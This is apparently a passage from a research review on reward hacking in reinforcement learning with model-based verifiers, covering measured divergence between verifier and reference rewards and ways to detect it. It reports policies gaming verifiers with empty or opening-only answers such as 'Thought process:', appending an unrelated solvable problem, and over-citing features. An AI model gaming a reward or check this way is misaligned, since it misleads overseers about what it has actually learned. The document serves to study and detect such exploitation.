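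For about 450 iterations, or 3.7 million rollouts, the reference reward from GPT-4o stayed close to the verifier reward in every run. Then, in the run with the fine-tuned verifier, the verifier reward surged. The reference reward fell late in that run, benchmark accuracy dropped, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had started to produce outputs with no answer, such as a single symbol. When the verifier was the original model or rules alone, the two rewards stayed close.

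GPT-4o had also labeled the verifier's fine-tuning data, so the verifier increasingly disagreed with the model it had been trained to match. GPT-4o itself can accept empty outputs, and if it did so here, the true gap was wider than the measured one.

Huang and colleagues saw the same divergence on Skywork-OR1, another mathematics dataset, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

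| Training problems | Curves part after | Test | Starting model | Rules only | Fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | About 450 iterations | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | About 400 iterations | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | About 200 iterations | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

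Each mathematics score in the table comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so the scores don't reflect what happened afterwards. As a result, the exploited verifier appears to be a small success in the DeepScaleR row. A developer who saw only this table could adopt the fine-tuned verifier without learning that its run had collapsed.

An earlier version of the paper showed an even larger advantage, 58.1 against 55.1. Most of it came from AMC 2023, a benchmark of 40 problems, where the exploited run's checkpoint solved 31 and the rules-only run's checkpoint solved 25, with one attempt per problem. The later version averages 32 attempts per problem, and most of the advantage disappears. On a small benchmark, sampling noise alone can therefore hide the effect of exploitation on held-out accuracy.

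On Skywork-OR1, even the best checkpoint scored 3.2 points lower than with rules alone. The loss was concentrated in the harder benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school problems) was almost the same, at 93.0% compared with 93.2% with rules alone, but accuracy on AIME 2024 (competition problems) was 16.8% compared with 22.6%. One possible explanation is that the policy stopped learning mathematics when the curves diverged, in which case only about 400 of the 700 training steps were useful.

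On WebInstruct-Verified, the gap grew to about 0.2, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond stagnated and then declined. The final model scored 35.9%, compared with 36.4% for the starting model. This is a difference of one question out of 198, so training had brought no measurable benefit.

Rules alone are a weak baseline here, because they accepted only 47% of correct responses in a test on this dataset. General-Verifier, another fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, is a fairer comparison, and its runs showed no sign of exploitation. Those runs reached 60.6% on the mathematics benchmarks after training on Skywork-OR1 and 45.0% on GPQA-Diamond. The exploited runs scored 5.1 and 9.1 points lower, respectively.

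As a control, Huang and colleagues repeated the DeepScaleR experiment with the discriminative verifier xVerify-3B-Ia in the same hybrid arrangement.

| Step | Verifier reward | Reference reward | Gap | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 | 6.9% |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 | 15.2% |
| 300 | 0.5233 | 0.5203 | 0.0030 | 18.6% |
| 350 | 0.5338 | 0.5303 | 0.0035 | 17.2% |
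| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 0.0035 | 16.2% |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 | 19.3% |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 | 21.7% |

The gap between the verifier reward and the reference reward stayed below 0.004 at every checkpoint, including those after step 450, where the other run had gone wrong. Between steps 400 and 450, the verifier reward dropped by 0.03 and the reference reward by almost the same amount, so the reward can fall without a verifier error.

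False positives and false negatives partly cancel, so the verifier could have made more errors than this small gap indicates. On a fixed set of DeepScaleR responses, this hybrid verifier rejected 2.3% of the correct responses. If it did the same during training, the gap at step 550 implies that it accepted about 3.5% of the wrong responses. That rate is low, and the improvement on AIME 2024 is separate evidence that the policy was learning mathematics.

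One run cannot establish that discriminative verifiers are safe, and xVerify-3B-Ia differs from the exploited model in size and training data as well as output. Lyu and colleagues add some support, since none of the exploits they planted took hold in three runs on hard problems with the smaller xVerify-0.5B-I.

### Verifiers without a reference answer

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, December 2025) reported a much faster divergence. Its verifiers receive the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer, so they have to judge the mathematics directly. The runs are therefore weaker evidence about verifiers that compare answers with a reference, but they isolate the effect of one exploit unusually well.

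The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which first learned a fixed response format from 113,000 worked solutions. It then trained with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with 16 rollouts for each. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned three verifiers from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- ORM outputs only a verdict on the whole solution.
- PRM labels each step as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict.
- PRM-CoT also writes an explanation before each label.

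For all three verifiers, the final verdict determined the reward. With PRM and PRM-CoT, the verifier reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps. With ORM, training progressed smoothly until about step 400 and then suddenly collapsed. Accuracy on MATH-500 and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems fell to nearly zero.

The policy had learned to add a second problem that it could already solve to its response. In one example, the assigned problem asked how many minutes a woman's walk takes at a certain speed, including her stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer is 204. The policy worked out her original speed, 2.5 kilometres per hour, and submitted that number as its answer. It then added an unrelated exercise, multiplying a two-entry matrix by −1/2, solved it correctly, and repeated it. The verifier gave this response a reward of 1.0, apparently because it judged the matrix exercise instead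 of the assigned problem.

A verifier with a reference answer could have compared the matrix with 204. This verifier had none, so it could only check whether the mathematics it was given was sound, and the mathematics in the appended exercise was sound. The policy exploited the verifier by using its real skill on a problem of its own choice, without needing to find a strange string of symbols.

Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit with three format rules, enforced by a short program. A response had to contain exactly one answer field and exactly one boxed expression, with nothing after the answer, or it earned no reward. The policy trained with PRM-CoT, which had driven accuracy to nearly zero without these rules, now averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. The same policy averaged 43.9% when trained with reference answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning.

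The problem had not shown up in the verifiers' scores on a fixed test. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, PRM scored 67.5 and PRM-CoT 65.7, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o.

The policy also exploited ORM, which complicates the case for discriminative verifiers because ORM writes no reasoning that the policy could steer. This happened several hundred steps later than with the other two verifiers. The reference answer may therefore contribute as much to xVerify's resistance as the absence of written reasoning. A reference answer is not enough on its own, because R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B also had one for every problem and the policy still exploited it.

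### Early saturation, slow parting and late jumps

The curves part in different ways, and the shape offers clues about the cause.

In early saturation, the verifier reward approaches its maximum in the first part of the run, as with PRM and PRM-CoT. This requires an exploit that the verifier accepts almost every time and that the policy already produces fairly often. Appending another problem probably meets both conditions, since language models learn from textbooks and websites where one exercise follows another. Once every rollout receives a reward of 1, only the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model, and the penalty in these runs was very small. The gap between reward and accuracy is then close to its maximum, with a reward of 1 and an accuracy near 0.

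The gap between verifier reward and true accuracy tends to widen gradually, over much of the run, when the policy can exploit the reward a little at a time. Rahman and colleagues also tested a reward that gave 60% of its weight to PRM-CoT's verdict and 40% to the share of steps that PRM-CoT marked as correct. A solution with one bad step out of five scores 0.8 on the second part, but splitting its four good steps into 19 raises that score to 0.95. The policy learned to split steps this way. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, with the same correct answer. The reward rose steadily, but this formula produced the lowest final accuracy of the four they compared.

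Another of their reward formulas divided the credit for each step by the number of steps. The policy trained with it raised its reward in the opposite way from the previous policy, by putting its whole solution into a single step.

Slow parting is also the oldest of the three shapes in research on language models. In 2022, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had a name, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for reward models that predict human preferences. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its preferences and optimised a policy against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting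 policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks where log d equals α/β − 1. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the training step, so d grew roughly in proportion to the step and the formula also describes the curve over training time. The value of α was nearly the same for all proxies, while β depended on their size, and larger proxies gave better gold scores.

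Gao and colleagues also considered a proxy score equal to the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. The gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly, so the observed fall must have another source. This parallels the difference between random and systematic errors in binary verifiers.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) returns to the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It finds that the attainable gold score grows roughly with the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the useful divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, which explains why more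 data postpones the problem so slowly. Both studies concern reward models with continuous scores and no reference answer, so their formulas may not apply to a verifier that accepts or rejects.

A late jump follows a long period in which the verifier reward and true accuracy agree, as in the DeepScaleR run with the fine-tuned verifier and in the ORM run. As in the growth example, the jump does not require a sudden cause. The long agreement can mislead an engineer, because it shows only that the policy had not yet produced the exploit often enough to affect the average reward.

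The verifier reward may jump much less than accuracy falls. When an exploit has replaced all other outputs, accuracy is zero and the verifier reward equals the exploit's acceptance rate. Suppose the policy had a verifier reward of 0.55 from genuine attempts, about the level of the xVerify run. Switching to an exploit that the verifier always accepts would raise the reward by 0.45. Switching to a lone opening brace, which R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted for 63% of problems in Lyu and colleagues' tests, would raise it by only 0.08.

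The reward curve can even remain smooth while accuracy collapses. Rahman and colleagues show this with INTUITOR, which uses no verifier and rewards the policy for its own confidence. The reward rose steadily throughout training, but accuracy collapsed after about 150 steps, even with 16 attempts allowed per problem, because the policy had learned to give wrong answers with great confidence.

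## Which reference score can reveal the gap

A reward gap can widen because the training verifier has started to accept exploits or because the reference checker has started to make more mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of rubric rewards, scores responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's curve by a constant, so divergence between the curves is evidence of exploitation even if neither judge is accurate.

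This works only while the bias stays fixed, but a checker's bias depends on the responses it grades. A checker that accepts bare headings shows no bias until the policy starts to write them. The choice of reference therefore matters most late in a run, when the policy's outputs differ most from those used to test the checker.

### Rule-based rescoring

A rule-based program is the reference that takes the least compute. It needs almost none, and a lone brace or "Thought process:" cannot pass it. Its weakness is recall, the share of correct responses it accepts. Huang and colleagues measured recall for three common implementations on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model.

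| Problems | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The Verl program mostly compares text, while the other two parse mathematical notation. Even so, rules rejected the answer n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 because the reference answer wrote the same number as a binomial coefficient.

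Recall was also lower for stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to hard problems that only those models can solve. A policy gets stronger during training, so the recall of a rule-based reference may fall within a single run. Suppose that 60% of rollouts are correct throughout and recall falls from 0.94 to 0.78. The rule-based score then drops from 0.56 to 0.47, and the gap grows by almost ten points even though the policy has not exploited the verifier.

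Engineers who train with a hybrid verifier already have this reference, because the rules check every rollout. The gap between the verifier reward and the rule-based score is the share of rollouts that only the model accepted. That share includes correct answers that the rules wrongly rejected, along with some ordinary mistakes by the model. Among DeepScaleR responses that the rules had rejected, GPT-4o agreed with 69% of the acceptances by R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and 90% of those by General-Verifier. A growing share is therefore ambiguous, but a person can usually resolve it quickly by reading some of the rollouts, since a correct answer such as 45° for a reference of π/4 is easy to distinguish from an exploit such as a lone brace.

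Rule-based checkers are a poor reference for answers written in words. VerifyBench, a benchmark for answer checkers with human-checked labels, includes multiple-choice and text answers as well as numbers. Zhao and colleagues report that the rule-based program math-verify is 67% accurate on this benchmark, compared with 94% for GPT-4o.

### A stronger model

A strong language model can read unusual notation and text answers. To test GPT-4o as a reference, Huang and colleagues had two people judge 1,000 responses from five datasets. GPT-4o agreed with them at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues found a kappa of 0.90 on 500 other responses.

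In these responses, a model had tried to solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges outputs that contained no answer. The table shows each judge's acceptance rate for three of these outputs.

| Output and problems | GPT-4o | GPT-o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solution", GSM8K | 40.1% | 29.3% | 5.9% | 90.5% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K | 53.6% | 37.3% | 6.4% | 90.8% |
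| A blank space, MATH | 29.0% | 8.5% | 57.7% | 70.0% |
| A blank space, AIME | 3.9% | 0.4% | 56.2% | 17.9% |

A verifier's agreement with people on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether it will reject empty outputs. Qwen2.5-72B reached a kappa of 0.88, almost the same as GPT-4o's, but it accepted empty outputs 67% of the time on average, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

When both checkers wrongly accept the same exploit, the measured gap is smaller than the true one. If a policy trained on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier answered every problem with "Solution", the verifier reward would be about 0.91 and GPT-4o's score about 0.40. The measured gap of 0.50 would still be large enough to alert an engineer, but one who trusted GPT-4o's score would believe that the policy solved 40% of the problems when it solved none. The gap disappears only if both checkers accept the exploit equally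 often.

It can help to leave the question out of the judge's prompt, so that the judge sees only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of the empty outputs then fell from 88% to 0% on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. On the open-ended questions in NaturalReasoning, it fell only from 62% to 50%, and a judge often needs the question there to interpret the answer. Zhao and colleagues report this test for two Qwen models, so the effect on GPT-4o is uncertain. Huang and colleagues included the question in their GPT-4o prompt.

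Asking the same judge to reason first and taking the majority verdict of five is less dependable. This method lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of empty outputs from 67% to 51%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%.

A small specialised model may be a better reference than a large general one. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge, Master-RM-7B, on ordinary verdicts plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. Its agreement with people matched GPT-4o's, and it accepted only 0.1% of the empty outputs. That result covers one family of exploits and does not show how the model would handle others, such as a policy that chooses a different problem to solve.

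A model-based reference costs money for every response it marks, but having it mark the same rollouts as the training verifier makes a gap of two or three percentage points visible at no extra cost. If both mark the same 1,000 rollouts and disagree on 4% of them, the standard error of the gap is about 0.6 points. If they mark separate samples of 1,000 and each accepts about half, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

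### Held-out benchmarks

A benchmark usually has its own scoring method, so it can expose a policy that has stopped solving problems even if every model-based checker accepts the exploit. But it measures the policy's ability, so it cannot show which rollouts the verifier got wrong.

Benchmarks are also noisy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so if a policy solves 20% of them on average, its score from one attempt per problem has a standard error of up to 7 points. Averaging 32 attempts per problem reduces the error to at most 1.3 points but requires 960 long responses per checkpoint. To limit computation, Huang and colleagues used single attempts for their training curves and 32 attempts only for the best checkpoint of each run. A dip of a few points in such a curve is hard to interpret until later checkpoints confirm it.

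Some exploits barely change a benchmark score, either because they replace only wrong responses or because the policy uses them mainly on problems harder than those in the benchmark.

### A panel of judges

Using several models from different companies should reduce the risk that the reference shares the training verifier's blind spots. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Scale AI, May 2026) applies this idea to rubric rewards. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered open-ended questions in medicine and science, and a training verifier checked each answer against question-specific criteria. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same criteria to the same answers, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training verifier's had to come from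 their verdicts, which the researchers call verifier failure.

To focus on what the policy had just learned, they checked every 25 steps which criteria the training verifier credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share of these new credits, weighted by each criterion's importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
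|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the verifier reward climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off, whereas with GPT-OSS-120B the two scores moved together. In medicine with GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

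In 36% of the wrong credits, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. The researchers conclude that these are general weaknesses of rubric checking. But both verifiers come from OpenAI, so their shared origin could also explain the similarity.

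The panel is a less reliable reference than one would expect from its size. The researchers compared its verdicts with about 3,200 expert labels in each field using macro-F1, a score that weights passes and fails equally and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Checker | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, unanimous rejections | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

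On this test, the panel agreed with the experts hardly more than GPT-OSS-120B did. The panel rejects 15% to 28% of that verifier's new credits, and some of those rejections may be mistakes. The researchers call their exploitation rates a lower bound because the panel rejects a credit only when every judge does, but the rates are a lower bound only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right.

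HealthBench, a separate benchmark, strengthens the case against GPT-4o-mini. It scores medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, and in this study GPT-4.1 was the grader. In the GPT-4o-mini run, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. In the GPT-OSS-120B run, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level. Each configuration was trained only once, so the difference between the runs could be due to chance.

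### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Panel members often make the same mistakes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong.

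More accurate judges can make even more similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Adding weaker open models to a larger group of frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate (91.5%) than that of the original three (93.3%).

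Neither experiment compared answers with a reference answer, so the exact correlations may not carry over. Models from different companies seem to differ more on empty outputs. GPT-4o rarely accepted a blank space on AIME problems, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it more than half the time.

When judges differ like this, the result depends heavily on how the panel combines their votes. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted the word "Solution" as an answer 40.1% of the time, GPT-o1 29.3% and Claude 4 Sonnet 5.9%. A panel that requires all three judges to accept an answer would therefore accept "Solution" on at most 5.9% of problems. If one acceptance were enough, the panel would accept it, and miss the exploit, on at least 40.1%. Requiring all three to accept catches more exploits of this kind but also rejects more correct answers.

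### Faults in the rubric itself

A panel of judges that uses the same rubric as the training verifier cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls this a rubric-design limitation and tests for it by having the panel compare answers from before and after training, first with the rubric and then without it. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not.

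The trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, so they rewarded added material and did little to penalise errors. Judges can favour one style over another, but such a preference less easily explains the drop in factual correctness.

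For verifiers that compare answers, the closest equivalent is a wrong reference answer. The training verifier, the rules and the panel all reward a policy that learns to give that answer, because they compare its output with the same reference.

A panel also takes the most compute of the model-based references. Grading 300 answers with three judges takes at least 900 calls per checkpoint, or about 17,000 over the 475 steps of the longest runs with a checkpoint every 25 steps. That is practical for a study, but much less practical for checking every rollout.

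### An exact reference

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by deliberately adding flaws to the verifier. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the panel study for not explaining why verifiers are weak. It introduces a testbed that adds known biases to a training verifier, so researchers know in advance what the policy could exploit.

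*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* adds a reference that computes the true score of every rollout. In its task, a gate is a list of rules that allows or blocks an action by a software agent. The gate checks ten features of a request, such as the user's role, the login method and whether the message contains passwords. The policy receives the request, the rules and the gate's decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A good explanation cites the features that determined the decision and no others.

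There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can examine them all. A set of features is sufficient if the gate makes the same decision whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if it would no longer be sufficient without any one of its members. The true score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal set, and R is the share of a minimal set that the explanation covers, using whichever set fits best. The program deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

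The researchers weakened this checker in seven different ways. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each weakened version and, as a control, against the exact checker. All runs began from the same fine-tuned model, which had a true score of 0.731 on 96 requests to gates outside the training set. Where a table cell has two values, they come from two random seeds. The gaps come from small tests during training.

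| Training checker | Final true score | Final gap | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0, 0 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Rewards any sufficient set | 0.667, 0.639 | +0.46, +0.56 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Rewards R and ignores P | 0.692 | +0.47 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 | +0.23 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 | −0.03 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
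| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 | −0.15, −0.16 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 | −0.20 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| Uses a gate with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | −0.31, −0.38 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Treats related features as one | 0.844, 0.806 | +0.02, 0.00 | 6.2 to 4.2, 4.0 to 5.4 |
| Uses a language model to read the citations | 0.865 | +0.04 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

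The clearest exploit appeared with the sufficiency checker, which rewards any sufficient set of features and does not penalise extra ones. A set that includes every feature is always sufficient, so the policy learned to cite more features. In one late rollout, it cited eight features, only three of which mattered. Precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, which gives a true score of 0.55, but the sufficiency checker gave 1.0. On the 96 held-out requests, the first of these runs ended with a verifier reward of 0.940, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

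The policy fitted the extra features into shorter explanations, which shrank from 65 words to 57 in the first run and from 68 to 58 in the second. A count of cited features would have revealed the exploit, but a length curve would not have, because explanations shrank in much the same way with the exact checker.

The size of the gap did not reliably indicate how much the policy was harmed. Deleting a rule from the checker's copy of the gate produced a gap with a magnitude above 0.3, but the policy learned about as well as with the exact checker. The faulty checker scored explanations too low but still ranked them in nearly the right order, and GRPO learns mostly from the ranking within a group. Randomly misreading 15% of the features lowered the true score about as much as the sufficiency checker did, but the gap was negative, so an engineer who watched only for a positive gap would have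 missed the damage. When the checker tested only the stated decision, nearly every rollout passed and the policy learned nothing from most steps.

The language-model judge, Claude Haiku, did no measurable harm. It overrated explanations at the start (0.884 against a true 0.731), and the researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit it. But a later audit found that the judge preferred the worse of two explanations only about 9% of the time, and the run finished level with the exact-checker runs. This is limited reassurance about model-based verifiers in general, because it comes from a single run. The judge also only listed which features an explanation cited, while a program calculated the score, so the judge never had to decide whether an answer was correct.

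### What replicated

The researchers then rewrote the training software and repeated the experiment in eight new configurations, with Qwen3-4B and another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency checker did worse than the exact checker in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The policy also cited more features each time. The checker that ignored P did more damage than the sufficiency checker. The two checkers that had been harmless, one with a missing rule and one with merged features, stayed harmless in the matching setup.

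The amount of damage did not replicate. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original experiment, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. Neither the number of trainable parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference, but starting from a better model raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087 for Phi-3.5-mini. Training the weaker Phi model for 300 steps instead of 150 left no measurable damage (−0.011, with a standard error of 0.037), even though the model kept citing more features.

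The experiment covers explanations of rule-based decisions by models of about 4 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about mathematics or larger models. The researchers also tried training on 14 real, publicly available sets of access rules. Those tasks were so easy that most training steps gave no learning signal, and the researchers could not distinguish any of the damage from zero.

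Even a score calculated by a program can hide an exploit if its formula doesn't penalise the behaviour enough. The researchers tested models from the original experiment on five of the real rule sets. The policy that had learned to cite too many features had the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall, of the six models. It scored 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the untrained model, though the margins of error overlapped. Its recall was 96.5% because it cited nearly everything, but its precision was 70.2%, among the lowest of the six. Plotting precision and recall separately would have exposed the exploit.

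### When two references disagree

If two references give the same rollouts different average scores, at least one average is off by at least half the difference. Examining the rollouts they score differently usually shows which one, which the averages alone cannot do.

Suppose the training verifier accepts 56% of 1,000 rollouts, GPT-4o accepts 55% and a rule-based program accepts 47%. The gap is 0.09 when measured against the program and 0.01 when measured against GPT-4o, and the two references disagree on at least 80 rollouts. If most of those contain correct answers in unfamiliar notation, the program is wrongly rejecting them. If most contain no answer, GPT-4o is wrongly accepting them, as the training verifier does. If an engineer reads a random 50 of 80 disputed rollouts and finds no exploits, the engineer can be 95% confident that exploits make up less than about 6% of the 80, or fewer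 than 5 of the 1,000 rollouts.

A panel and a benchmark can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. If the panel's scores show a growing gap while benchmark accuracy still rises, the policy may be learning to solve some problems and exploiting the verifier on others. In that case, the panel's rejections should cluster on the harder training problems. If benchmark accuracy falls while every reference agrees with the training verifier, the cause may be a flaw in something they share, such as the rubric or the reference answers. Overfitting could also explain the drop. Judging a sample of responses without the rubric, or solving some of the training problems independently, can help separate these explanations.

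Rollouts on which the references agree need checking too, because reading only disputed ones cannot uncover a mistake that all the references share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges have in common. In a training run, some of those examples should be recent rollouts that every checker accepted, labelled by a person who works out the answer independently. Examples from the start of the run cannot replace these, because they include few of the outputs that the policy has since learned to produce.

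## Sudden changes in response length

Almost every training run logs response length, and the mean often falls or rises sharply within a few dozen steps when an exploit becomes dominant.

Response length changes because reasoning is rewarded only indirectly. In most runs, the reward depends entirely on the verdict on the answer, so intermediate steps matter only if they make acceptance more likely. If the verifier accepts responses with reasoning at rate p and responses without it at rate q, reasoning changes the acceptance rate by p − q. Suppose a policy solves half of its problems with reasoning and would guess 2% of the answers correctly without it. With an accurate verifier, reasoning raises the acceptance rate by 0.48. If the verifier accepts a bare heading 90% of the time, reasoning lowers the acceptance rate by 0.40, and training removes it.

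Standard GRPO speeds up the removal. It averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout, so at equal advantage each token of a 5-token rollout counts 100 times as much as each token of a 500-token rollout. The DAPO and Dr. GRPO variants drop this average, but p − q is still negative under them.

Mean response length also falls as a short exploit spreads. If exploits have 5 tokens and honest responses have 500, the mean is 500 − 495x, where x is the exploit's share of rollouts. For the hypothetical exploit that grew from 0.1% to 95% of rollouts in 200 steps, the mean would be 495 tokens at step 50, 442 at step 100, 252 at step 141 and 31 at step 200. On the training curve, this would look like a sudden drop in the second half of the run.

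### A policy that stopped after its first line

Zhao and colleagues began to study the weaknesses of judges after one of their own training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 problems from WebInstructSub, a collection of questions from the web, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy generated four responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each problem in a single pass, for a total of 120,000 rollouts. They used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, with normalised rewards and a small KL penalty.

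During the run, the mean response length dropped sharply to fewer than 30 tokens. The KL divergence from the starting model surged, because that model would rarely end a response so early. Neither change appeared in a comparison run that did not collapse. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 other problems from the same collection.

| Complete response | Share of responses |
|---|---|
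| "Thought Process:" | 94.26% |
| A promise to work step by step (seven wordings) | 4.28% |
| An announcement that a list of steps will follow (four wordings) | 0.68% |
| An offer of help (one wording) | 0.02% |

These 13 openings account for 99.2% of the responses, and none of them contains an answer. The judge still rated about 90% of the responses as correct, so the reward gap was close to 0.9.

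Each of the openings is a plausible first line of a genuine solution, so the policy could already write it and only had to end the response there. That probably made the exploit easy to find by chance, since any genuine attempt that broke off early would have tested it.

The judge's leniency is harder to explain. In later tests, Zhao and colleagues instructed judges to reject incomplete solutions, but Qwen2.5-72B still accepted "Thought process:" as a response to 91% of GSM8K problems, 88% of MATH problems and 82% of AIME problems. They suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response. This would fit their finding that acceptance falls steeply when the prompt omits the question. The AIME figure fits less well, because a judge that replies with a single word is unlikely to have solved four-fifths of the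 competition problems first.

### Short answers under other rewards

Similar drops occur when the reward comes from a list of criteria or from checks on individual claims. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric training run in which the mean response length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. The resulting policy scored below the untrained model.

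Verifier error may not be the only cause of such a collapse. The rubrics that Plesner and colleagues used include criteria with negative weights, which penalize faults in a response. An empty response meets few criteria, positive or negative, so even an accurate verifier would score it near zero, which is better than the negative score of a bad answer. A policy whose long answers mostly earn penalties could therefore learn to produce empty responses. Plesner and colleagues did not examine which errors lead to which training outcomes.

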